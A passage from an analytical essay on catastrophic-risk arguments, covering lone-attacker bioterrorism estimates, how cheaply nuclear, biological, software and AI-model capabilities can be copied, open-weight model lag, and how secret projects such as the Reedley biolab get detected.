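Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a step of this kind. To cause a global catastrophe, he writes, an engineered organism has to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it. Whether it spreads depends almost entirely on its surroundings, including the bodies and behaviour of its hosts, so he thinks even a superintelligent AI could not predict this from the organism's design. The only way to find out is slow and expensive testing, which he judges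 to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could make such an organism. He therefore argues that governments should look for the large signatures such a programme would leave, and worry less about restricting what ordinary biologists can obtain.

Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger only when the chain is short, and their model can easily include a single very hard step. Montague says they saw weak actors as most of the danger and presents this as a correction, but the disagreement is over whether the step exists. Montague's multiples are judgements, not measurements, and an attacker might skip the testing and hope the organism works. He replies that an untested new organism would most likely fail to spread, since most genetically altered organisms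 can't thrive in the wild. An attacker could use a familiar disease instead, but doctors would already know it. This is a good argument against weak actors causing a global catastrophe, but a much weaker one against their causing an epidemic that kills tens of thousands, because familiar diseases already do that.

Specialists disagree about which actors to worry about. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. It attributes about 5% of that risk to accidents by well-intentioned scientists and most of it to private attackers. The writer believes many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, but admits that these estimates rely on "vibes and heuristics". Others think lone attackers already get too much attention. In *The Continued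 Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, who complain that AI companies' focus on a single person with a virus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed attempt to quantify the risk from lone attackers. Righetti defines a lone attacker as one to five people who want to cause harm and do not take orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. That death toll is far below Bostrom's threshold of devastation, so the model is relevant to premise 1 but not to whether the world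 contains a Type-1 vulnerability.

Righetti multiplies six quantities. The first is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. The second is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and the third is the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where others might stop them. The fourth is the yearly chance that such a person tries, the fifth is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does. He makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The numbers of capable actors and attempts below are products of the central values in his detailed tables.

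| Group | People | Laboratory success | Real-world success | Capable actors | Yearly chance of trying | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 in a million | 0.00585 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 in a million | 0.00156 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 | 0.01 in a million | 0.00026 |

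Righetti's summary labels the row of real-world rates as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his derivation shows that they are success rates. A reader who took the label literally would subtract them from 100% and get more than 230,000 capable actors instead of the correct product of just under 100,000.

Together, the attempts create a 0.77% chance of a release each year. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.15%. Biology PhDs make up only a fifth of the capable actors but account for three-quarters of the attempts, because Righetti assumes that they are much more likely to try. They are more aware that the option exists, and their better odds of success might encourage them.

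Righetti's own baseline is also 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, but he calculates it differently. He gives each quantity a range, draws values at random from those ranges 100,000 times and reports the median result. When the ranges are lopsided, the median can differ from the product of the central values, and the close match on the yearly risk is partly luck. For deaths, multiplying 0.15% by his central figure of 2.5 million per epidemic gives 3,750 a year, but he reports 2,000, with a range from 146 to 35,000.

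This matters for the net-harm sense of the claim because a small chance of an enormous epidemic can account for most of the expected harm while barely affecting the median. If Righetti's results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as his range suggests, their average is about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year.

#### What changes if AI helps

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. First, a randomised trial finds that AI enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory. Second, AI helps such graduates draw up attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. If AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

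To get these figures, he raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the chance that people without a biology PhD will try, since better odds might tempt more of them. He does not change the real-world success rates, although the second threshold is about planning. AI would make planning easier, but the additional people who succeeded in the laboratory would be less able on average, and he assumes these effects roughly cancel.

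The number of capable actors rises elevenfold in his simulations, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newcomers are less likely to try. So *p* falls as *N* grows, but not nearly enough to cancel the increase. On the central values, the biology PhDs' share of attempts drops from three-quarters to about a fifth, so weak actors come to make most of the attempts, much as Sandberg and Nelson would expect when steps become easier. Without the assumption about temptation, the central values give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, which removes nearly half of the increase.

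In another scenario, AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable actors stays the same and the yearly risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because each epidemic kills more people. Making the technology more powerful may therefore matter more than further increasing the number of people who can use it.

#### How much weight the figures can bear

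Official statistics give a good idea of how many people hold science degrees, but it is harder to estimate how many of them would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti found about two comparable cases in thirty years, which suggested a rate of 0.01 per million science graduates a year. The 32 recorded plots against US presidents since the Second World War suggested a rate nearer 0.1 per million. He also surveyed 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and their answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. He thought some of the answers were unreasonably high and relied more on the historical comparisons.

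The historical record is incomplete because police don't publicise every plot they stop. Public sources list about eight incidents involving one poison in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year set out to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a rate that is right for one decade can be badly wrong for the next. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

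The laboratory success rates depend on persistence as well as skill. Righetti estimates that, of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. But the survey answers imply that most of the science graduates who could succeed today would work at it for at least six months. An AI system would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the majority who give up sooner. Trials with real novices could test whether any system does so.

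Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic combines rough guesses, including a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic. If none could, every attacker who relied on a known design would fail, however many there were. Attackers' chances of success are therefore linked, so the yearly risk would not accumulate over the decades as it would if each attempt were independent.

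Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the baseline risk was 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.01% to 1%, rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) if AI crossed both thresholds. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his analysis, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been. The historical record doesn't settle the question either, because even if the risk had been 1.4% a year, the top of Righetti's baseline range, there would have been about an even chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years.

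If AI makes many more people capable, and the people who were already capable become no less dangerous, the risk has to rise. How far it rises is less certain, because that depends mostly on the chance that a capable person tries to cause harm, the input with the poorest evidence. Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. He does not estimate the benefits of the same AI systems, in medicine or elsewhere, so his figures support the claim that risk rises but leave open whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

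### Estimates that do not count actors

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) includes an estimate of the risk of human extinction that doesn't use the number of people who could carry out an attack. The estimate is what the paper calls a naive extrapolation from past terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. Deaths in such attacks roughly follow a power law, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. If there is one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people is 14 in a million. If a tenth of those attacks led to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be a little over one in a million.

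The same rule gives a yearly chance of about 1% for an attack that kills at least 10,000 people. That is higher than Righetti's baseline for lone attackers, though it also covers organised groups and chemical weapons. The method extrapolates from small attacks to ones many orders of magnitude larger, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far. It also takes both the frequency and the severity of attacks from past data, so it can't account for a rise in the number of capable actors. This second defect is more serious here because the argument is about such a rise.

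Experts can at least take new developments into account. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts surveyed in three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was, within five years, to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

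The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure mentioned for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons or attack computer networks. With practical safeguards, all 24 risks remained above 5% and five remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

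A chance of 10% over five years is about 2% a year, and 21.5% is nearly 5% a year. Both figures are higher than Righetti's 1%, but they cover a far broader range of events. The category for weapons and cyberattacks includes deliberate misuse by anyone, from a lone attacker to a government, and an expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. At the value per life that Righetti uses, the threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to almost $9 trillion, about 90 times the threshold for financial losses.

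Saeri and colleagues caution that the results are averages of what the panel believed, not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The compound formula would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 if the 24 risks were independent and 18 of them had a chance of exactly 10% and the other six exactly 5%. But the categories overlap, so the formula would count some catastrophes twice. For example, a catastrophe caused by a biological weapon that somebody used AI to design could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

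## What makes a dangerous technology cheap to copy

Premise 2, that copies become cheap, explains where the extra capable actors would come from. If the first working version of a technology costs *F* and each further copy costs *c*, then developing the first version and making *n* further copies costs *F* + *nc*. The developer pays *F*, but someone who copies the technology pays only *c*, so the premise depends mainly on *c*. A fall in *F* also matters, but mostly to people who can't get a copy and would have to develop their own.

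Copying information costs almost nothing because duplicating a file doesn't use it up, while each copy of an object takes new materials and labour. Making most weapons requires both a design and materials, so the cost of a copy depends on whichever is harder to get.

| Technology | First working version | A further copy | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About $2 billion in 1940s money | Very expensive without a plant to make the material | Fissile material |
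| Pathogens | Nothing for a natural disease, possibly a great deal for a new one | Cheap for someone with a sample and the skill | Skill and access to samples |
| Attack software | From about $1,000 upwards | Almost nothing | Targets that nobody has repaired |
| Printed firearms | Some months of a designer's time | Nothing for the file, modest for the gun | Ammunition and reliability |
| AI model weights | Many millions of dollars | Almost nothing | Chips to run the model |

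### Why nuclear weapons stayed expensive

The physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and had no access to classified information, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

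They had no bomb, though, because they had no fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998) attributes more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made this material, and only about 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs. Once the plants existed, the United States could make more bombs for far less than the first. But an outsider who stole the complete design would have saved only a small part of the cost. Soviet spies stole much of the design, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants.

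The wartime uranium plants were huge and used as much electricity as a city. Gas centrifuges, in use since the 1960s, do the same work in much smaller buildings with far less power. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued that centrifuges had undermined the policy of restricting equipment exports to keep bombs scarce. He found that in past centrifuge programmes, small teams with ordinary engineering skills had often succeeded with little foreign help. He concluded that most states could now do the same, so preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on whether states want the weapons than on whether anyone will sell them the equipment.

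The record of actual weapons programmes does not fit this well. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), found that successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average and later ones about seventeen, even though centrifuges had become available. He blamed bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and still had no working plant when it gave up in 2003. Defenders of export controls add that a ten-year delay is useful because it gives governments time to negotiate or apply sanctions. Kemp could answer that a badly run programme is slow with any technology, and that Libya failed by trying to buy what it should have learned to make. I doubt the historical record alone can separate these explanations, because states that struggled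 were often badly managed, under sanctions and not fully committed, all at once.

The dispute is only about states. A private group would still need uranium, a plant and years of undisturbed work, and none has come close. Centrifuges have therefore weakened the choke point for governments that want a bomb, but they have not yet made nuclear weapons cheap to copy in the sense premise 2 requires.

### Organisms, guns and software

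Living things are the only objects that copy themselves, so somebody with a sample and the right skills can grow more at little cost. This is why Joy thought biological weapons would be easy to duplicate once a government had created them. A natural disease already exists, so nobody has to pay *F* to develop it. For an engineered disease, *F* includes the testing that Montague considers enormously expensive. Scientists publish genetic sequences freely, but turning a sequence into an organism takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't fully convey.

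The difference between the file and the object is clearer with printed firearms. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told him to take it down, and he did, but copies had already reached file-sharing sites. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for printing guns at home, after police noticed videos he posted online.

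The guns themselves were harder to copy well. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some partly printed. The weapons jammed repeatedly. He failed to get inside but killed two people. Designs have improved since, and resistance fighters in Myanmar used printed guns after the 2021 coup, largely as a stopgap until they could get factory-made ones. But even a perfect printed gun would be no deadlier than an ordinary one, so it fails premise 1 even though it satisfies premise 2. Where shops sell guns legally, it also adds little to what people can already buy.

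Attack software consists entirely of information. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it. Within three months two attacks that used the stolen code, WannaCry and NotPetya, had spread around the world, and the White House put the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion. Copying the tools had cost the thieves a tiny fraction of what the agency spent. The case is good evidence that copying is cheap, but it is weak evidence about private attackers because Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

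Such software also stops working as people repair their systems, so an attacker needs a steady supply of new tools, and the cost of developing the first version matters more than it does for a gun. AI is reducing that cost. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

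### AI models

An AI model costs far more to develop than to copy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover all the company's work, including serving customers, so a single model costs much less to develop. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run.

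Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Barnett puts the best open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If training costs $100 million and the drive costs $100, the original costs a million times as much as a copy.

Nobody can undo the copying, either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that a developer who publishes weights can't recall them, and that licences are hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Barnett argues that even the deletion of an unpublished model may be impossible to verify. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, so a government that had deleted them all might be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development,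 gives this as one reason to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

A copied AI model is only useful to someone who can run it, and running it costs money. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the prices of running models on simulated attacks against computer networks. A long run cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far through the attack. These are advertised prices, and someone who bought the chips would pay much more up front, but neither sum would stop a determined person.

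#### What RAND found

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, says a recent study by her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. The study also found that users can remove the safeguards on published weights. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, with technical, practical and motivational barriers along the way. The study therefore supports premise 2 much more strongly for AI models themselves than for biological weapons.

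Developers can't take back a model once they publish it, which is a reason to test it with particular care first. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, another RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four testing standards that account for the special risks of open weights, then reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. The developers had never agreed to these standards, and a model that fails them isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developers are making an irreversible decision with less evidence than Paskov and colleagues think it requires.

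### How fast the price falls

People who can't obtain a suitable model would have to train one, so they benefit only when the first cost falls. Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and that a group could afford $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. If it falls tenfold a year, it reaches $10 million after one year, $1 million after two, and $10,000 after four. In general,

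years needed = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

At a threefold yearly fall, that is log 10,000 ÷ log 3, or about 8.4 years.

Estimates of how quickly training methods become more efficient differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At twofold the group would wait about 13 years, and at sixtyfold a little over two. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware, which would turn a threefold yearly fall into a nearly fourfold one and cut the wait from 8.4 years to about 6.8.

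Small groups may gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new type of network and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help far more at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023 and attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes of this kind. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years for improvements that work equally well at any scale. So the cost could fall quickly from $100 million to $1 million, then much more slowly to $10,000.

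Researchers have better data on the price of using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. That cost fell five- to tenfold a year. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Part of the decline came from competition between sellers, which doesn't lower costs for someone running a private copy. Better methods accounted for about a threefold decline a year.

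Other measurements show prices falling faster. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had fallen 40-fold a year, and that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold across different tests and scores. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they priced the whole test. Newer models often cost less per word but produce many more words before they answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that prices were falling 13-fold a year. Any of these rates is fast enough to make an expensive capability affordable within a few years, but they measure the price of using models that somebody else has already trained.

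### How far open models lag behind

Anyone who can download a model only has to wait for an open-weight model to match the best closed one, and doesn't need training to get cheaper.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
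| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag behind closed ones has clearly been less than a year recently, but the figures don't show it shrinking steadily. The gap AISI measured narrowed, while the lag on Epoch's general index grew from three months to four. Measuring the lag in months can also make the difference in capability look small. The four-month lag on Epoch's index equaled eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made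 in April 2026.

These lags also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, but in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service. Most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from a few Chinese companies. If they stopped publishing, the lags would grow, and outsiders would have to steal weights or wait for training to become cheap. Premise 2 is therefore true of AI today partly because a handful of firms choose to publish weights, a choice they could reverse for future models but not for those already released.

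### Whether yesterday's capability is dangerous

By the time a capability is cheap enough to spread, the leading companies have something better. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models grew between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and do more work on each question. A private group with an old model would face governments and companies with new ones.

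This is a good reply where the danger depends on relative strength, as it often does in computer security, where defenders can use the better model to find and repair weaknesses first. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The reply is weaker where the danger depends on an absolute level of capability. If a model could guide a novice through making a known virus, it could still do so after better models appeared, because people would be no more resistant to the virus than before. A better model would help only if somebody used it to develop and distribute a protection in time.

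Cheap AI models may not have passed such a level yet. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds in biology had not been crossed (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). If a closed model does cross one, the added danger from publishing a similar model depends on what people could already do with the closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this added danger as unclear. But if the recent lags held, the public would have a comparable model within about three to ten months of the crossing, and would still have it after frontier models improved further.

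## What makes copying possible in secret

Premise 3, that copying can go unseen, may be true of one dangerous technology and false of another, depending on what a project leaves for outsiders to notice. A stolen AI model fits on a pocket-sized drive, while enriching uranium takes a plant full of machines.

### What gives a project away

The first sign of a secret project is often the materials it buys, because suppliers keep records and may be suspicious of an unusual order from a customer with no obvious need for it. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's network to Libya, and the discovery helped end both the network and the Libyan programme. Large projects also need buildings, which satellites can photograph, and electricity, which a supplier has to provide and bill for.

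Staff can expose a secret project. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Secrets can also come out when insiders quarrel with their employers or get arrested for something unrelated.

A test can reveal a project to the whole world. North Korea's first nuclear explosion, in 2006, was weak by military standards, but seismographs in many countries recorded it. A project must also dispose of its waste, and even residue can expose it. In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop where Iran had denied using any nuclear material. Every other sign also becomes harder to hide as a project goes on, because each extra month gives suppliers, neighbours and staff another chance to notice something or to talk.

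Harmless work leaves many of the same traces as dangerous work. In July 2026, a report of a chemical smell brought federal agents and hazardous-materials crews to a home in Irvine, California (Robles, 2026, *Hazmat response tied to teen's garage lab in Irvine, California*). The resident was an 18-year-old graduate doing independent cancer research. It was the second such visit of the year, and the family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals (Silva, 2026, *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*).

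An overseer can use a signature to decide where to look, but somebody still has to work out what the activity is for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 harmless amateurs work at home for every person building a weapon, and that neighbours report 1% of the amateurs and half of the weapon-makers. Police following up these reports would visit 200 harmless households for every dangerous one.

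### Secret methods, projects and identities

Keeping a method secret makes copying rarer because few people know how to do it. Szilard wanted this kind of secrecy for fission. A secret project may use a public method, but outsiders don't know that the group is using it, so the police have no reason to step in. With a secret identity, everyone can see the act but not who did it. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, which made them very hard to punish, but defenders at least knew which hacking tools to prepare for.

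Premise 3 is about secret projects because preventive policing has to find them. The argument is strongest when the method is public and the projects are secret, because many people can then make copies and the authorities can't tell who is making them.

### Fewer people and less time

A simple model shows why cheap copying and secrecy tend to go together. Let *q* now be the chance that any one insider exposes the project in a given month, by talking, making a mistake or getting caught. With *k* insiders working for *T* months, the project has *kT* chances of exposure. If these are independent, the chance that it stays unseen is

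(1 − *q*)^(*kT*)

At a *q* of 0.2%, the results are as follows.

| Insiders | Months | Chance of staying unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 9% |
| 50 | 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 24 | 87% |
| 3 | 2 | 99% |

The chance of keeping a project secret depends only on *kT*, the number of staff multiplied by the time, so halving the staff helps exactly as much as halving the time. Cheap copying usually reduces both, because a copier can repeat what worked without employing people to try things that fail, as the first developer had to.

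The weakest assumption is that *q*, the chance that one person leaks the secret in a given month, is the same everywhere. The Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people for about three years, or about 3.6 million person-months. For a 50% chance of staying secret, it would have needed a *q* of about two in ten million. Most of the workers did not know what their plants were for, so they could not have given away much. Wartime censors also restricted what newspapers printed, but a few people who did know the purpose of the work passed information to the Soviet Union.

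The model also leaves out outsiders who might notice something. If they have a monthly chance *s* of exposing the project, the chance of staying unseen becomes (1 − *q*)^(*kT*) × (1 − *s*)^*T*. With *s* at 2%, three people working for 24 months have a 53% chance of staying unseen instead of 87%. Cutting members would hardly help a group this small, but finishing in six months would raise its chance to 85%.

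When copying is common, some copiers will get caught even though each is very likely to escape. If 1,000 three-person groups each worked for two months, insiders would expose about 12 of them. The authorities would then know that copying was happening, but not where the other groups were.

### The Reedley and Las Vegas laboratories

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules in the Californian farm town of Reedley, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. There was also a putrid smell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). Inside she found workers packing test kits, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and refrigerators and freezers holding thousands of vials. Some vials were labeled with the names of serious diseases, some had only a code, and many had no label.

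Harper told the county and the FBI. Local officials said the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later, believing the site held no weapons of mass destruction, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a November 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Officials returned with a warrant in March 2023. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, came in May, after the local congressman intervened. Its staff counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents by reading labels, but did not test any samples.

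The local authorities then destroyed the vials under a court order. Officials said that during this work they found a freezer labelled with the name of a far deadlier disease, but they had no photograph of the label. The committee called the CDC's response unacceptable, a criticism the agency "strongly disputes", Newsweek reported. Disposal cost $350,000, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026).

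The man in charge, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen living under a false name and wanted in Canada, where a court had ordered him to pay C$330 million for stealing intellectual property. His company imported faulty COVID-19 tests from China and sold more than a million of them as American-made and officially authorised, for nearly $4 million. In May 2026 a federal jury convicted him on all 12 counts, which covered fraud, distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*.

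None of the charges against the operator of the Reedley biolab concerned the pathogens (Mid Valley Times, *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud*, 2026). His lawyers have asked for a new trial, and the court has scheduled sentencing for 14 December 2026 (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026).

#### The house in Las Vegas

In April 2025 a cleaner at a house in Las Vegas went into the garage, which was usually locked. The manager rented out rooms in the house through sites such as Airbnb. In the garage she saw refrigerators, beakers of reddish liquid and laboratory equipment. She later said that she and a handyman became badly ill. She told the authorities in early January 2026, about nine months after her visit (Pezenik, 2026, *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house*).

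Police and the FBI searched the house on 31 January and 1 February. Investigators linked it to Zhu, who had been in custody since October 2023, though his lawyer denied that he was involved in a laboratory there. The contents had arrived in late 2023, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC). They therefore sat in the garage for about two years after the authorities knew about Reedley.

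The FBI took 1,266 samples and said in March 2026 that most of the material it recovered was consistent with components for diagnostic test kits. It also found vaccine components and some older virus samples. Genetic sequencing showed that the viruses were neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public (KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*).

This is reassuring but incomplete. The SNCTC presentation lists only 15 items as tested, with more tests to follow, and many samples had decayed too far to identify with certainty, as Howell (2026) notes in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*. Even if investigators had chosen 15 samples at random and found them all harmless, up to about 18% of the rest could still be harmful, at 95% confidence.

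#### What stayed hidden, and for how long

Zhu's company was receiving money by June 2017, at least five years before anyone inspected it closely. In mid-2022, a customer who had bought faulty tests sued and got a court to order an inspection of the company's earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection found refrigerators with pathogens in juice and soda containers, and animals in a space open to the rest of the building. Zhu then moved the business to a warehouse in Reedley, where Harper found it within months. Both the customer and Harper came across the pathogens by accident, because the customer was looking for fraud and Harper for building code violations.

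Zhu concealed his identity and what he kept in the refrigerators, but not the existence of the business. It had a website, a public employment agency supplied some of its staff, and complaints from thousands of customers could have reached a regulator. The business also showed nearly all the signatures described above. It had bought pathogens from respectable American laboratories, rewired the warehouse to power more than 30 refrigerators and freezers, and put dead mice in an ordinary dumpster. The House committee complained that the United States had no system for monitoring such places.

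People also saw things without acting on them. Employees testified that they knew the sales were dishonest but feared losing their jobs and being hurt by Zhu. So *q* depends on what insiders understand and what they stand to lose, and it can be low even among people with no loyalty to the project. The Fresno inspection did not lead the authorities to the pathogens at once, and even Harper's report did not persuade the FBI that it had a weapons case. Preventive policing requires somebody to notice a signature, understand it and have the authority to act.

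The case is poor evidence that anyone was secretly making a weapon. The FDA, CDC and FBI concluded that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to manufacture COVID-19 tests and had posed no risk to humans. The House committee saw no clear purpose for the pathogens in the fraud, and it could not explain payments of more than $1.3 million from Chinese banks. But it too judged that the labelled agents, apart from the one on the disputed freezer, did not fit a weapons programme. Howell speculates that the two sites might have been test beds for AI-designed weapons, but concedes that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal. Nobody can now check these explanations by testing the Reedley vials.

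Zhu showed that a private person can keep dangerous samples for years in a country with capable police. But keeping samples is much easier than making a weapon from them, and a weapons project might have left more traces or attracted a more serious investigation.

### Hidden nuclear plants and drug laboratories

States have hidden much larger projects. Before the 1991 Gulf War, thousands of Iraqis worked on enriching uranium, and foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the programme until inspectors uncovered it after the war. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had been building for about six years. Two years later the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had another enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom.

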